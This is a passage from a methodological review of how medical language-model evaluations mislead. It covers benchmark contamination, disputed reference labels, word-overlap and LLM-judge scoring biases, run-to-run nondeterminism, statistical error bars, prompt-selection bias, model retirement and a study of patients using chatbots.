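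Ren and colleagues suggest that developers tune medical models mostly on exam questions and synthetic cases, which prepare them poorly for real records. That may explain MedGemma's result, but the base model seems to matter more. The HuatuoGPT-o1 training added 8.8 points to Llama and only 0.6 to Qwen, which started 12 points higher. All the models built on Llama improved, yet none of them beat Qwen3-8B, a newer general model that scored 43.6% with no medical tuning. The results therefore show that a gain on exams is a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of the change on records, but they don't show that exam training generally harms performance on records.

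GPT-5 had the highest MR-Bench score, 64.1%. Some of its errors may not be medical errors, because the reference label is what the doctors at one Boston hospital did. MR-Bench is also easier than real practice in one respect, because the model starts with information that the admitting doctor lacked. The diagnoses come from billing codes, which hospitals normally assign after discharge.

### Contamination

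If a test question and its answer appear in a model's training data, the model becomes more likely to give that answer and may reproduce it without working it out. Zero-shot testing does not prevent this. If a model would get 70% of a test right without memorisation but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. The extra six points will not carry over to new patients.

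MedQA has been public for years, and some of its questions would be useful for detecting memorisation. Ren and colleagues found questions that refer to pictures missing from the dataset. One asks which numbered zone on a slide of a spleen matters for a child's infections. Without the slide, a model can only guess the number or remember it, so a high score on such questions would be strong evidence of contamination.

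The cleanest check for memorized test questions is an exam held after the model's training data ended. Japan's February 2024 licensing exam met this condition for o1-preview, which did no worse on it than on MedQA. But such exams go out of date quickly, and one that postdates GPT-6 Astra's training data would have to be from May 2026 or later. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate.

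Another option is to use private data, such as NYU's unpublished notes. But some private tests draw on published material. InclusionMed keeps its diagnostic benchmark private, but it adapted the 312 cases from reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. McKinney and colleagues warn about this source because published case reports may be in the training data. Rewriting a case makes it harder to recognise, but a model may still link an unusual set of symptoms to the published diagnosis.

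Researchers can also alter questions that the model may have seen. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models were then asked to answer both versions, reasoning step by step.

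| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

(The paper's text assigns the losses of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently from its table. These are the table's figures.)

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns and are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. The drops in score are too large to dismiss, but memorisation is only one possible cause. MedQA often asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, which a model can answer by comparing the options. In the altered version, the model has to reject every remaining option, including a fairly good second choice. This is harder for anyone, and no doctors took the altered test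 for comparison.

A better design would make the same change to old questions and to questions written after the model's training data ended. An equal drop in accuracy on both would mean the new option is harder, while a larger drop on the old questions would point to memorization. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may lose less, but the study didn't test them.

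### When the reference label is the problem

Suppose two clinicians agree on the urgency of 80 out of 100 cases, and a test uses one clinician's ratings as its labels. A model that perfectly matched the other clinician would score 80%. A model that scored 90% might not judge urgency any better, because it might only have learned the habits of the clinician who wrote the labels.

Physicians often disagree on the tasks used to test models. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) used MEDEC, a set of 3,848 clinical texts. Annotators had inserted one medical error into about half of them, and a model must detect whether a text contains an error, find the sentence and correct it. Two physicians did the same tasks. On the 242 texts given to both, they agreed 69.0% of the time on whether there was an error and 57.9%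 of the time on the sentence.

Here the annotators inserted the errors themselves, so the right answer does not depend on opinion. But a text they left unchanged may still contain something a careful doctor would question, and the test counts that objection as a false alarm. The physicians' judgments of whether a text contained an error matched the labels in 79.6% and 71.6% of texts. GPT-5, given ten similar solved cases, matched them in 74.1%. A test on which practising physicians score 72% to 80% can't show much about a model that scores in the same range.

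One remedy is to accept a range of answers, as Mount Sinai did for half of its vignettes. This avoids marking a defensible choice wrong but makes the test easier, so researchers should also report the strict score.

Labels taken from records reflect local custom, so they need a different remedy. If a clinic's doctors prefer one of two equally good blood-pressure drugs, a test built on their prescriptions will mark the other as wrong. A zero-shot model can follow such a preference only if the prompt states it. CHI-Bench, one of the tests in InclusionMed, covers administrative work such as approving treatments for insurance and gives the model a handbook of rules to follow. The best models still completed only 25.3% of the cases, so missing rules don't explain all the failures.

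### How word overlap punishes a good answer

A free-text answer rarely matches the reference word for word, so many studies measure how similar the two are. ROUGE-1, a common metric, counts shared words. P is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply:

> ROUGE-1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

In a shortened version of a MEDEC case, the original sentence is wrong, and the reference correction is "The patient has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, given the double apical impulse."

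| Reply | P | R | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient has aortic stenosis, given the double apical impulse." | 8/10 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| "Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy." | 2/2 | 2/10 | 0.33 |

The sentence with the wrong diagnosis scores 0.80 because it differs from the reference by only two words, while a doctor who writes just the correct diagnosis scores 0.33.

The two physicians' results on MEDEC show the same effect. The one who was better at spotting errors had a ROUGE-1 of 0.386 on the corrections, against 0.726 for the other. In one case about a boy with repeated infections, the reference states the diagnosis, X-linked agammaglobulinemia. The physician with the lower score listed the same disease as a possibility and asked for further evaluation, which is about as good an answer.

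Newer metrics reduce the problem but don't remove it. BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings of text, gave the physicians 0.507 and 0.678, a gap about half as wide as in ROUGE-1. Among the nine models tested zero-shot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at saying whether a text contained an error but had by far the lowest score for corrections. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to Claude's caution, though they acknowledge that such metrics may penalise valid alternatives. Someone would have to read the corrections to tell whether their wording also lowered the score.

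Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of the reference answers, so it can raise the model's overlap score above its zero-shot score without making its answers medically better. Examples in the prompt can do the same, as they apparently did in IndoNutriQA.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

A rubric avoids word matching by listing what a good reply should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria. The conversations imitate real use but are not real records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. They came from synthetic generation and from people trying to make models fail. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes the grading, which works like this:

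1. Physicians write criteria for one conversation and give each a number of points, which is negative for things a reply should not do.
2. The tested model replies to the user's last message.
3. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 in the original version, decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the total of the positive points.
5. The average over all conversations is the model's score.

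Ren and colleagues publish a full example. A user asks for the definitive data on massive doses of vitamins for hair regrowth. The rubric has 17 criteria, and the positive ones total 75 points. Qwen 2.5 7B advised against massive doses, explained the risks and suggested seeing a doctor. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini disagreed about four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
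|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask the user to clarify | −9 | Met | Not met |
| Clarifies which vitamins the user means | 7 | Not met | Met |
| Says that large doses are unproven in people without deficiencies | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Warns that supplements may delay treatment of the cause | 4 | Not met | Met |

If the judges agreed on the other 13 criteria, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same reply 26 more points out of 75 than the other judge did, or 35 percentage points more. They disagreed partly over the word "clarifies", which could mean asking the user or just naming some vitamins. GPT-4.1-mini also made a clear mistake on the first criterion. It wrote that the reply had not asked for clarification, then marked the criterion as not met, perhaps because of the double negative.

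The rubric itself is questionable too. It takes off five points for discussing studies of specific vitamins, although the user asked for data.

The leniency also appeared across 500 HealthBench conversations. When Ren and colleagues had both judges grade the same replies, Qwen scored 24.7% with GPT-4.1 and 42.0% with GPT-4.1-mini. A hospital comparing two published HealthBench scores should therefore first check that the same judge graded both.

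OpenAI's own HealthBench paper reports that GPT-4.1, used as a grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but an agreement rate does not show whether a grader's errors raise or lower the score. Suppose physicians judge that a set of replies meets 50 of 100 criteria. One grader wrongly accepts ten criteria and wrongly rejects ten others, for a total of 50. Another wrongly accepts 20 and rejects none wrongly, for a total of 70. Both agree with the physicians on 80 criteria, but only the first matches their total. Anyone validating a grader should therefore compare totals as well as agreement rates.

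*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, uses a judge that has no training on its physicians' labels, so that the main scores do not depend on a judge specialised for the benchmark. Its developers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the physicians' decisions and checked it on 82,500 decisions about replies from 11 models absent from its training. Testing on unseen models is sensible because a judge may learn the quirks of the models in its training data and fail on a new one.

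### Current scores on HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench separated models well at first. In OpenAI's GPT-5 launch results, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 with reasoning 67.2%. InclusionMed had dropped the benchmark by November 2026 because the scores of eight quite different models had a standard deviation of four points or less.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a model. About a third come from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. Scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on a clinician's ordinary questions. Becker's, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, gives the scores at its launch in April 2026:

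| Who wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with web access and no time limit | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Rubrics reward thoroughness, so a doctor who writes three correct sentences will miss many criteria. The physicians' score of 43.7 therefore does not mean that they were wrong more than half the time. In the original HealthBench, completeness accounted for nearly 40% of the criteria and tracked the overall score most closely, as BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* reports.

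*InclusionMed* has results for newer models, which it called directly through APIs at a high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 was the judge. These are scores for some kinds of task in HealthBench Professional:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Clinical assessment and diagnosis | 67.7 | 62.9 | 59.4 |
| Treatment planning | 63.3 | 58.4 | 53.8 |
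| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 |

InclusionMed also divides all the tasks into five types of healthcare work, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on each. The model's overall score must therefore be higher than the 59.0 that OpenAI's specialised product reached in April.

Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may come from a scoring rule. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for the length of the reply, so that a model can't score higher just by writing more. InclusionMed also reports how many criteria each model met without this adjustment. On that measure, Opus 5.5 was ahead on the most common kinds of criterion: medical accuracy (77.4% against 75.6%), completeness (84.2% against 73.9%) and whether a clinician could act on the reply (86.2% against 75.7%). A busy clinician may well prefer the shorter reply, but a hospital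 that wants a thorough draft might rank Opus 5.5 higher.

The judge may also affect the score here, because OpenAI wrote the benchmark and an OpenAI model grades the answers. OpenAI has had physicians review more than 700,000 of its models' replies and turns their feedback into rubrics, so it may develop its models against criteria much like the benchmark's.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a system of several agents that they built on Google's Gemini models for their company, TietAI. One version scored 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 58.5 with a GPT-5 model. Judges may favour models from their own family, or Gemini 2.5 Pro may be more lenient. To separate these explanations, researchers would need both judges to grade replies from both families, with physicians grading a sample.

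Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that the score depends on how much of the conversation the model receives. They report that the standard script sends the model only the last user message, although 115 of the 525 cases have a follow-up question. A model might then be asked for a table of permitted foods without seeing the earlier question about which diet the user meant. Sending the whole conversation raised their score by 5.0 points with the Gemini judge and 6.3 with the GPT judge.

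Broader suites cover more kinds of work. MedHELM, for example, has 121 clinical tasks, including writing notes and administration, though McKinney and colleagues warn that its average can hide large differences between tasks. The score also depends on how results are combined. PhysicianBench, another test in InclusionMed, has 100 cases in a simulated record system, with 670 checkpoints in total. A case counts only if the model passes every checkpoint in it, so the ten models with the highest overall InclusionMed scores passed about 86% of the checkpoints but completed only half of the cases.

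## How repeated runs, prompt selection and model versions mislead

A test can give a different score when it is run again, even if the cases, reference labels and grader stay the same. The model might answer "yes" to the readmission prompt for the heart-failure patient on Monday and "no" on Tuesday. This is expected when the temperature is above 0, but it also happens at temperature 0.

### Why the same request gets different answers

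*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation at temperature 0 to rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

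A provider's server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the hardware splits up the sums. The number of other people using the model at that moment can therefore change the rounding in a hospital's request. The differences are tiny, but if "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first. In a long stretch of reasoning, one different token can change all the text after it.

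*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found that other traffic on a server can change the replies of two small open models doing clinical tasks, even at temperature 0. When nothing else was running on the server, 20 copies of a request got identical replies. With other traffic, the wording differed in four of the twelve conditions, but the clinical orders stayed the same.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran a larger test on commercial models. Each of 70 prompts asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter satisfied a given requirement. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two days to seven models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own API and a cloud company's. These are some of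 the first day's results:

| Model and route | Prompts whose label changed | Prompts whose cited passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 of 70 | 25 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 of 70 | 11 of 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 of 70 | 11 of 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 of 70 | 1 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

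Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, since the other models rejected or ignored the setting. Haiku varied more through Anthropic's API than through Amazon's. The difference in labels could be due to chance, but the difference in cited passages is too large for that. More labels changed with reasoning turned down in seven of the eight deployments where Suzuki could lower it. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, the number of prompts with changed labels rose from 14 to 42.

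Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each prompt on both days, but for one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label changed from the first day to the second, even though the model name stayed the same. A hospital that tested it on only one day would have seen no variation in its labels.

A hospital that runs a model on its own hardware can avoid this kind of variation. Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B with software that makes the model's calculations independent of batch size, and all 700 replies were identical. With that software off and eight programs sending requests at once, the text varied on 58 prompts and the label on five. The software made the run 18% slower. Suzuki works for GFLOPS, the company whose system the study tested, and measured only whether the replies were repeatable, not whether they were correct.

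The amount of variation between runs differs widely from task to task. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash triaged 499 vignettes twice at temperature 0 and changed its answer on two. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a model with web search changed its triage answer on 13 of 50 scenarios over ten runs. Ten runs give more chances to change than two, so the rates are not directly comparable. With free text, most of the variation may be harmless. When small open models answered consumer health questions in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), 76% to 99% of each model's replies were unique, but a measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.97.

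### Reporting the variation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in a score: which cases happen to be in the test, and how much the model's answers vary on each case. With n cases and K runs of each:

> variance of the score = (variance between cases + average variance within a case / K) / n

More runs per case shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a case correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per case cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds. After a handful of runs, the hospital gains more from collecting extra notes than from running the model again.

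Counting ten runs of the same 100 notes as 1,000 cases is a mistake. For a score of 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 independent cases and 1.3 points with 1,000. If the model gives nearly the same answers every time, the standard error stays near 4 points, however often a hospital repeats the test.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make a score steadier. At temperature zero, a model always gets right a note it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong a note it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within each case but increases the differences between cases.

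Two models tested on the same notes should be compared note by note. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 right and model B gets 75. If we treat the results as separate samples, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points. But if A alone is right on seven notes, B alone is right on two, and both are right or both wrong on the other 91, a note-by-note comparison gives a standard error of about 3 points. The difference is still not significant by the conventional standard, but the estimate is twice as precise with no additional notes.

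Average accuracy over repeated runs can hide a difference that matters to patients. A model with 80% accuracy might have an 80% chance of getting each note right on any run, or it might get the same 80 out of 100 notes right every time. A majority vote over five independent runs would raise the first model's accuracy to about 94% and leave the second's at 80%. A study should therefore also report how many cases received different answers between runs.

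Some developers publish how much scores vary between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on a benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back up clinical claims with exact quotations. GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 on one measure in three identical rounds, and the paper's main results use the first round. Medical papers rarely give this information. According to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, only 35% of 137 studies stated the number of queries.

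### No failures in 60 cases

Suppose the hospital tests a triage prompt on 60 emergencies and it misses none. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 times. At a miss rate of 5%, that chance is still 4.6%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 4.9%. There is a handy approximation:

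> highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of cases without a failure

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure among the 60 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7%.

Only cases in which a failure could occur count towards an estimate of how often a model fails that way. ClinicRealm's test of predicting death from early notes had 200 patients, but only the 20 who died could show whether a model misses deaths. A model that flagged all 20 could still miss up to 14% of deaths among other patients.

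Repeated replies about the same patient don't count as new cases either. By the formula behind these figures, ChatGPT Health's 128 correct replies in Mount Sinai's extra test would give an upper limit of 2.3% on its failure rate. But the replies covered only four conditions, and even if those were a random sample of emergencies, a system that failed on about half of all conditions could still get all four right. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those in real use, and textbook cases don't.

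### The best of 20 prompts

Choosing the prompt that scores best on a set of notes tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the hospital tries 20 prompts on the same 100 notes and keeps the best, and that every prompt is truly 80% accurate. Each measured score has a standard error of 4 points, so some prompts will score 76% and others 84% by luck. If the scores are independent, the highest will average about 87%, and there is a 94% chance that at least one prompt reaches 85%. On new notes, the chosen prompt will score about 80%.

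The bias is usually smaller in practice, because the prompts are tested on the same notes and fail on many of the same ones. If the correlation between any two prompts' scores is 0.5, the highest score averages about 85%. With 1,000 notes and independent scores, the bias is a little over two points.

The same problem arises when a team tries five prompts on two models at two effort levels, because it has tested 20 setups even if its paper describes only one. The team can avoid this by choosing a setup on one set of notes and then scoring it once on a held-out set, as Nori and colleagues did with Medprompt. If an engineer edits the prompt after a disappointing held-out score and tests again on the same set, that set has become another selection set.

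A confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection unless the calculation includes it. Modenesi and colleagues developed all their setups on the same recordings of surgical visits, and they acknowledge that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing the model and prompt.

### Leakage through the examples

Solved examples can carry test answers into the prompt. Software may choose past notes as examples because they resemble the one under test, as Medprompt does with exam questions. If the test note comes from the heart-failure patient's first hospital stay this year and the software picks the note from her second as an example, the prompt shows that she came back. To prevent this, the software has to exclude all of the test patient's notes when it picks examples.

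The leak that Modenesi and colleagues found in their study of surgical visits is harder to spot, because each test child's own prompt left out that child's labels. They generated the language model's outputs once and stored them, then for each test child trained the combined model on the stored outputs for the other 18. For three of the 19 children, some of those training outputs came from prompts that contained the test child's labelled examples.

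Modenesi and colleagues did not estimate how much this raised the scores. Their remedy is to generate new prompts and outputs for every split of the data, which requires more model calls.

### When the model's labels become data

Researchers often use a model's answers as data in a further analysis. For example, they might have a model label 10,000 notes by whether the patient lives alone, then test whether patients who live alone are readmitted more often. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion in this kind of work.

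One study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, such as marking sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, nearly all of them zero-shot, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted an error when the two analyses disagreed about whether a difference was significant or about its direction.

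Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models for about half. The smallest models therefore did no better than always reporting "no difference", which would also give a 50% error rate because the measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. In most errors, the analysis missed a real difference.

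A dishonest researcher could mislead much more by choosing the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one, and for 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, so some false findings would turn up by chance alone. A reader who sees only the published combination can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

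Careful prompt-writing did little to prevent errors. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, compared with 21% for the task. Error rates were highest, near 70%, for conclusions close to the significance threshold, partly because the strict scoring rule counts a p-value of 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with model labels as an error.

The newest proprietary model in the study was GPT-4o, and the researchers capped replies at 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but even accurate models in the study could still lead to false findings. Using 100 human labels alone kept the rate of false findings to about 10%, while adding uncorrected model labels raised it to 30–40%. However, a small human sample misses many real effects. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt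 before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

### Models that disappear before the evidence appears

OpenAI shut down API access to GPT-4 and o3-mini on 23 October 2026. Of the models tested in ClinicRealm, o3-mini had the best readmission score. OpenAI had already shut down o1-preview, which had overtaken Medprompt on medical exams, in July 2025, and GPT-5 will follow on 11 December 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but many clinical studies take longer than that. Once a model is shut down, outside researchers cannot rerun tests of it without a special arrangement.

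In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of papers published up to March 2026 and found 8,931 uses of identifiable models. GPT-4 accounted for 28%, GPT-4o for 15% and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 14%. In 42% of uses, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Open-weight models, which researchers can archive, made up 12% of uses.

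By the time a study is published, the models it tested are far more often out of date than withdrawn. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them about health. The median age of the newest model in each was 15.6 months. Of the papers published in 2026, 97% appeared after the developer had released a successor. Peer review explains only part of the delay. Among journal articles with usable dates, the newest model was typically already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days.

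*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average age of the newest model named in medical papers rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The models tested in randomised trials had a median age of 21 months, and half of the trials that named a model gave no version. If a trial reported its model only as "ChatGPT", it may have used a newer version than Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed, so the model's age may be overstated.

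Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag because researchers choose old models, not because trials are slow. They found that trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But there were only 22 such trials, and a slow trial can begin with a current family and end after that family is discontinued, so slowness could still be part of the cause.

Reviews add their own delay to that of the papers they collect. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, whose searches ended in June 2025, highlights the improving results of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Both models are now several generations old, and the review does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on those exams.

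*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) points out that an old result remains true of the system that produced it. The result becomes misleading when "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" is turned into a claim about language models in general. Claims about accuracy or rankings go out of date fastest, while findings about patients' trust or a ward's routines may last longer. In Iacono's sample of 40 papers, only seven identified the model precisely and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor model. That sample was hand-picked, but *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found a similar problem in 246 radiology studies, of which 28% gave the exact version and 36% the date of access.

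### What a success or a failure proves

These errors affect some claims more than others. Showing that a model can do a task takes only one setup that works, so it is much easier than showing that no setup does. A claim that a hospital can safely use a particular setup is about how often that setup fails.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | A clear success that neither guessing nor memorised answers explain | Failure in many setups that people tried hard to make work |
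| The model cannot do the task | Failure in many setups that people tried hard to make work | One clear success in any setup |
| This setup is safe enough to use | A low failure rate on many realistic cases, with the exact model, prompt and settings | Frequent failures in this setup, even if another does better |

One success is strong evidence of a capability only when luck is an unlikely explanation. A model that extracts all 14 drugs and doses correctly from a messy note can evidently do that kind of extraction. Correctly predicting one readmission is little evidence of skill, because a coin flip would be right half the time. Assessing forecasting ability requires a success rate over many cases.

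A failure is just as easy to overinterpret. Modenesi and colleagues titled their paper *Prompting is not enough*, but they limit the finding to one model, one prompt family and 19 patients, and they state that it does not show that language models are unsuited to the task.

A model can be capable of a task and still be unsafe in a particular setup. GPT-5.2 always identified the Macquarie group's own asthma emergency when answering in free text, but usually chose the wrong option when it had to answer with a letter. A hospital planning to use the letter format should judge the model by its results in that format.

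### Finding out what prompting missed

Organisations that test AI systems for governments treat elicitation as a separate stage. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of these organisations, places elicitation experiments alongside protocol design, before evaluators write the final code and run the test. The US standards agency NIST is drafting its own guide to benchmark tests. In NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a separate publication on statistics, the agency warns that common analyses confuse different kinds of performance and misjudge uncertainty.

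For the readmission question, researchers might begin elicitation by fixing blank or misread replies, which are easy to fix and can hide much of what a model can do. They can then try better prompts and more reasoning effort. They should decide in advance how much work to put into elicitation and divide it equally between the models. If one model gets two weeks of prompt-writing and the other gets an afternoon, the comparison mostly measures that difference in effort.

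Fine-tuning is one way to check whether the prompts missed something the model could do. In the study by Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, the zero-shot score understated by ten points what gpt-oss-120b could do after fine-tuning. But the gain may come either from knowledge the prompt failed to draw out or from something new the model learned from the labels.

A learning curve can help show whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or brought out an ability it already had. The researchers would fine-tune copies of the model on 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 notes and test each copy on the same held-out set. If most of the gain comes with the first 50 notes, the model probably had the ability already and learned how to apply it to the task, because 50 notes contain little information about which patients return. If the gain grows steadily over thousands of notes, the model more likely learned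 something new, and its zero-shot score may have been a fair estimate of what it could do without local data.

If fine-tuning brings no improvement, that strengthens the case that the model cannot do the task but does not prove it. The learning rate may have been wrong, the labels noisy or the training set too small, or training on answers alone may have suppressed the model's reasoning. Researchers can check the procedure by running it on a related task that the model is known to be able to learn.

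Few outsiders can make this check on the strongest models, and OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning leaves them fewer options. Tuning an open model instead gives only indirect evidence, because the two models had different training before either received the hospital's notes. A hospital researcher who gets poor results from Claude Fable 5.2 can report the prompts, settings and hours spent, and conclude that those attempts failed.

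## From a test score to a decision about medical use

A hospital can test a model carefully and still not know whether to use it, because in practice patients or staff have to supply the facts and act on the answers. Few studies test models under these conditions. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, only 1,048 used real patient data, including 19 prospective randomised trials, and the other studies used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions.

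### What the public achieved with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the most informative study of patients' use of LLMs. They preregistered it, publishing their design and analysis plan before collecting data, and recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They revised each one until they agreed on the right action, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered.

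The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also sent the full scenarios to the models zero-shot, 60 times each.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
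| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, and about 43% of all choices were right.

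Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important facts, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

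The fall from about 95% to under 35% may overstate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when they worked alone, they had more chances to be right. The participants were also acting out scenarios, which might not mention a stiff neck, for example, while a person with a real headache could answer a question about one. These objections don't affect the comparison with the control group, which had the same scenarios and scoring.

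### Why cheaper tests missed the problem

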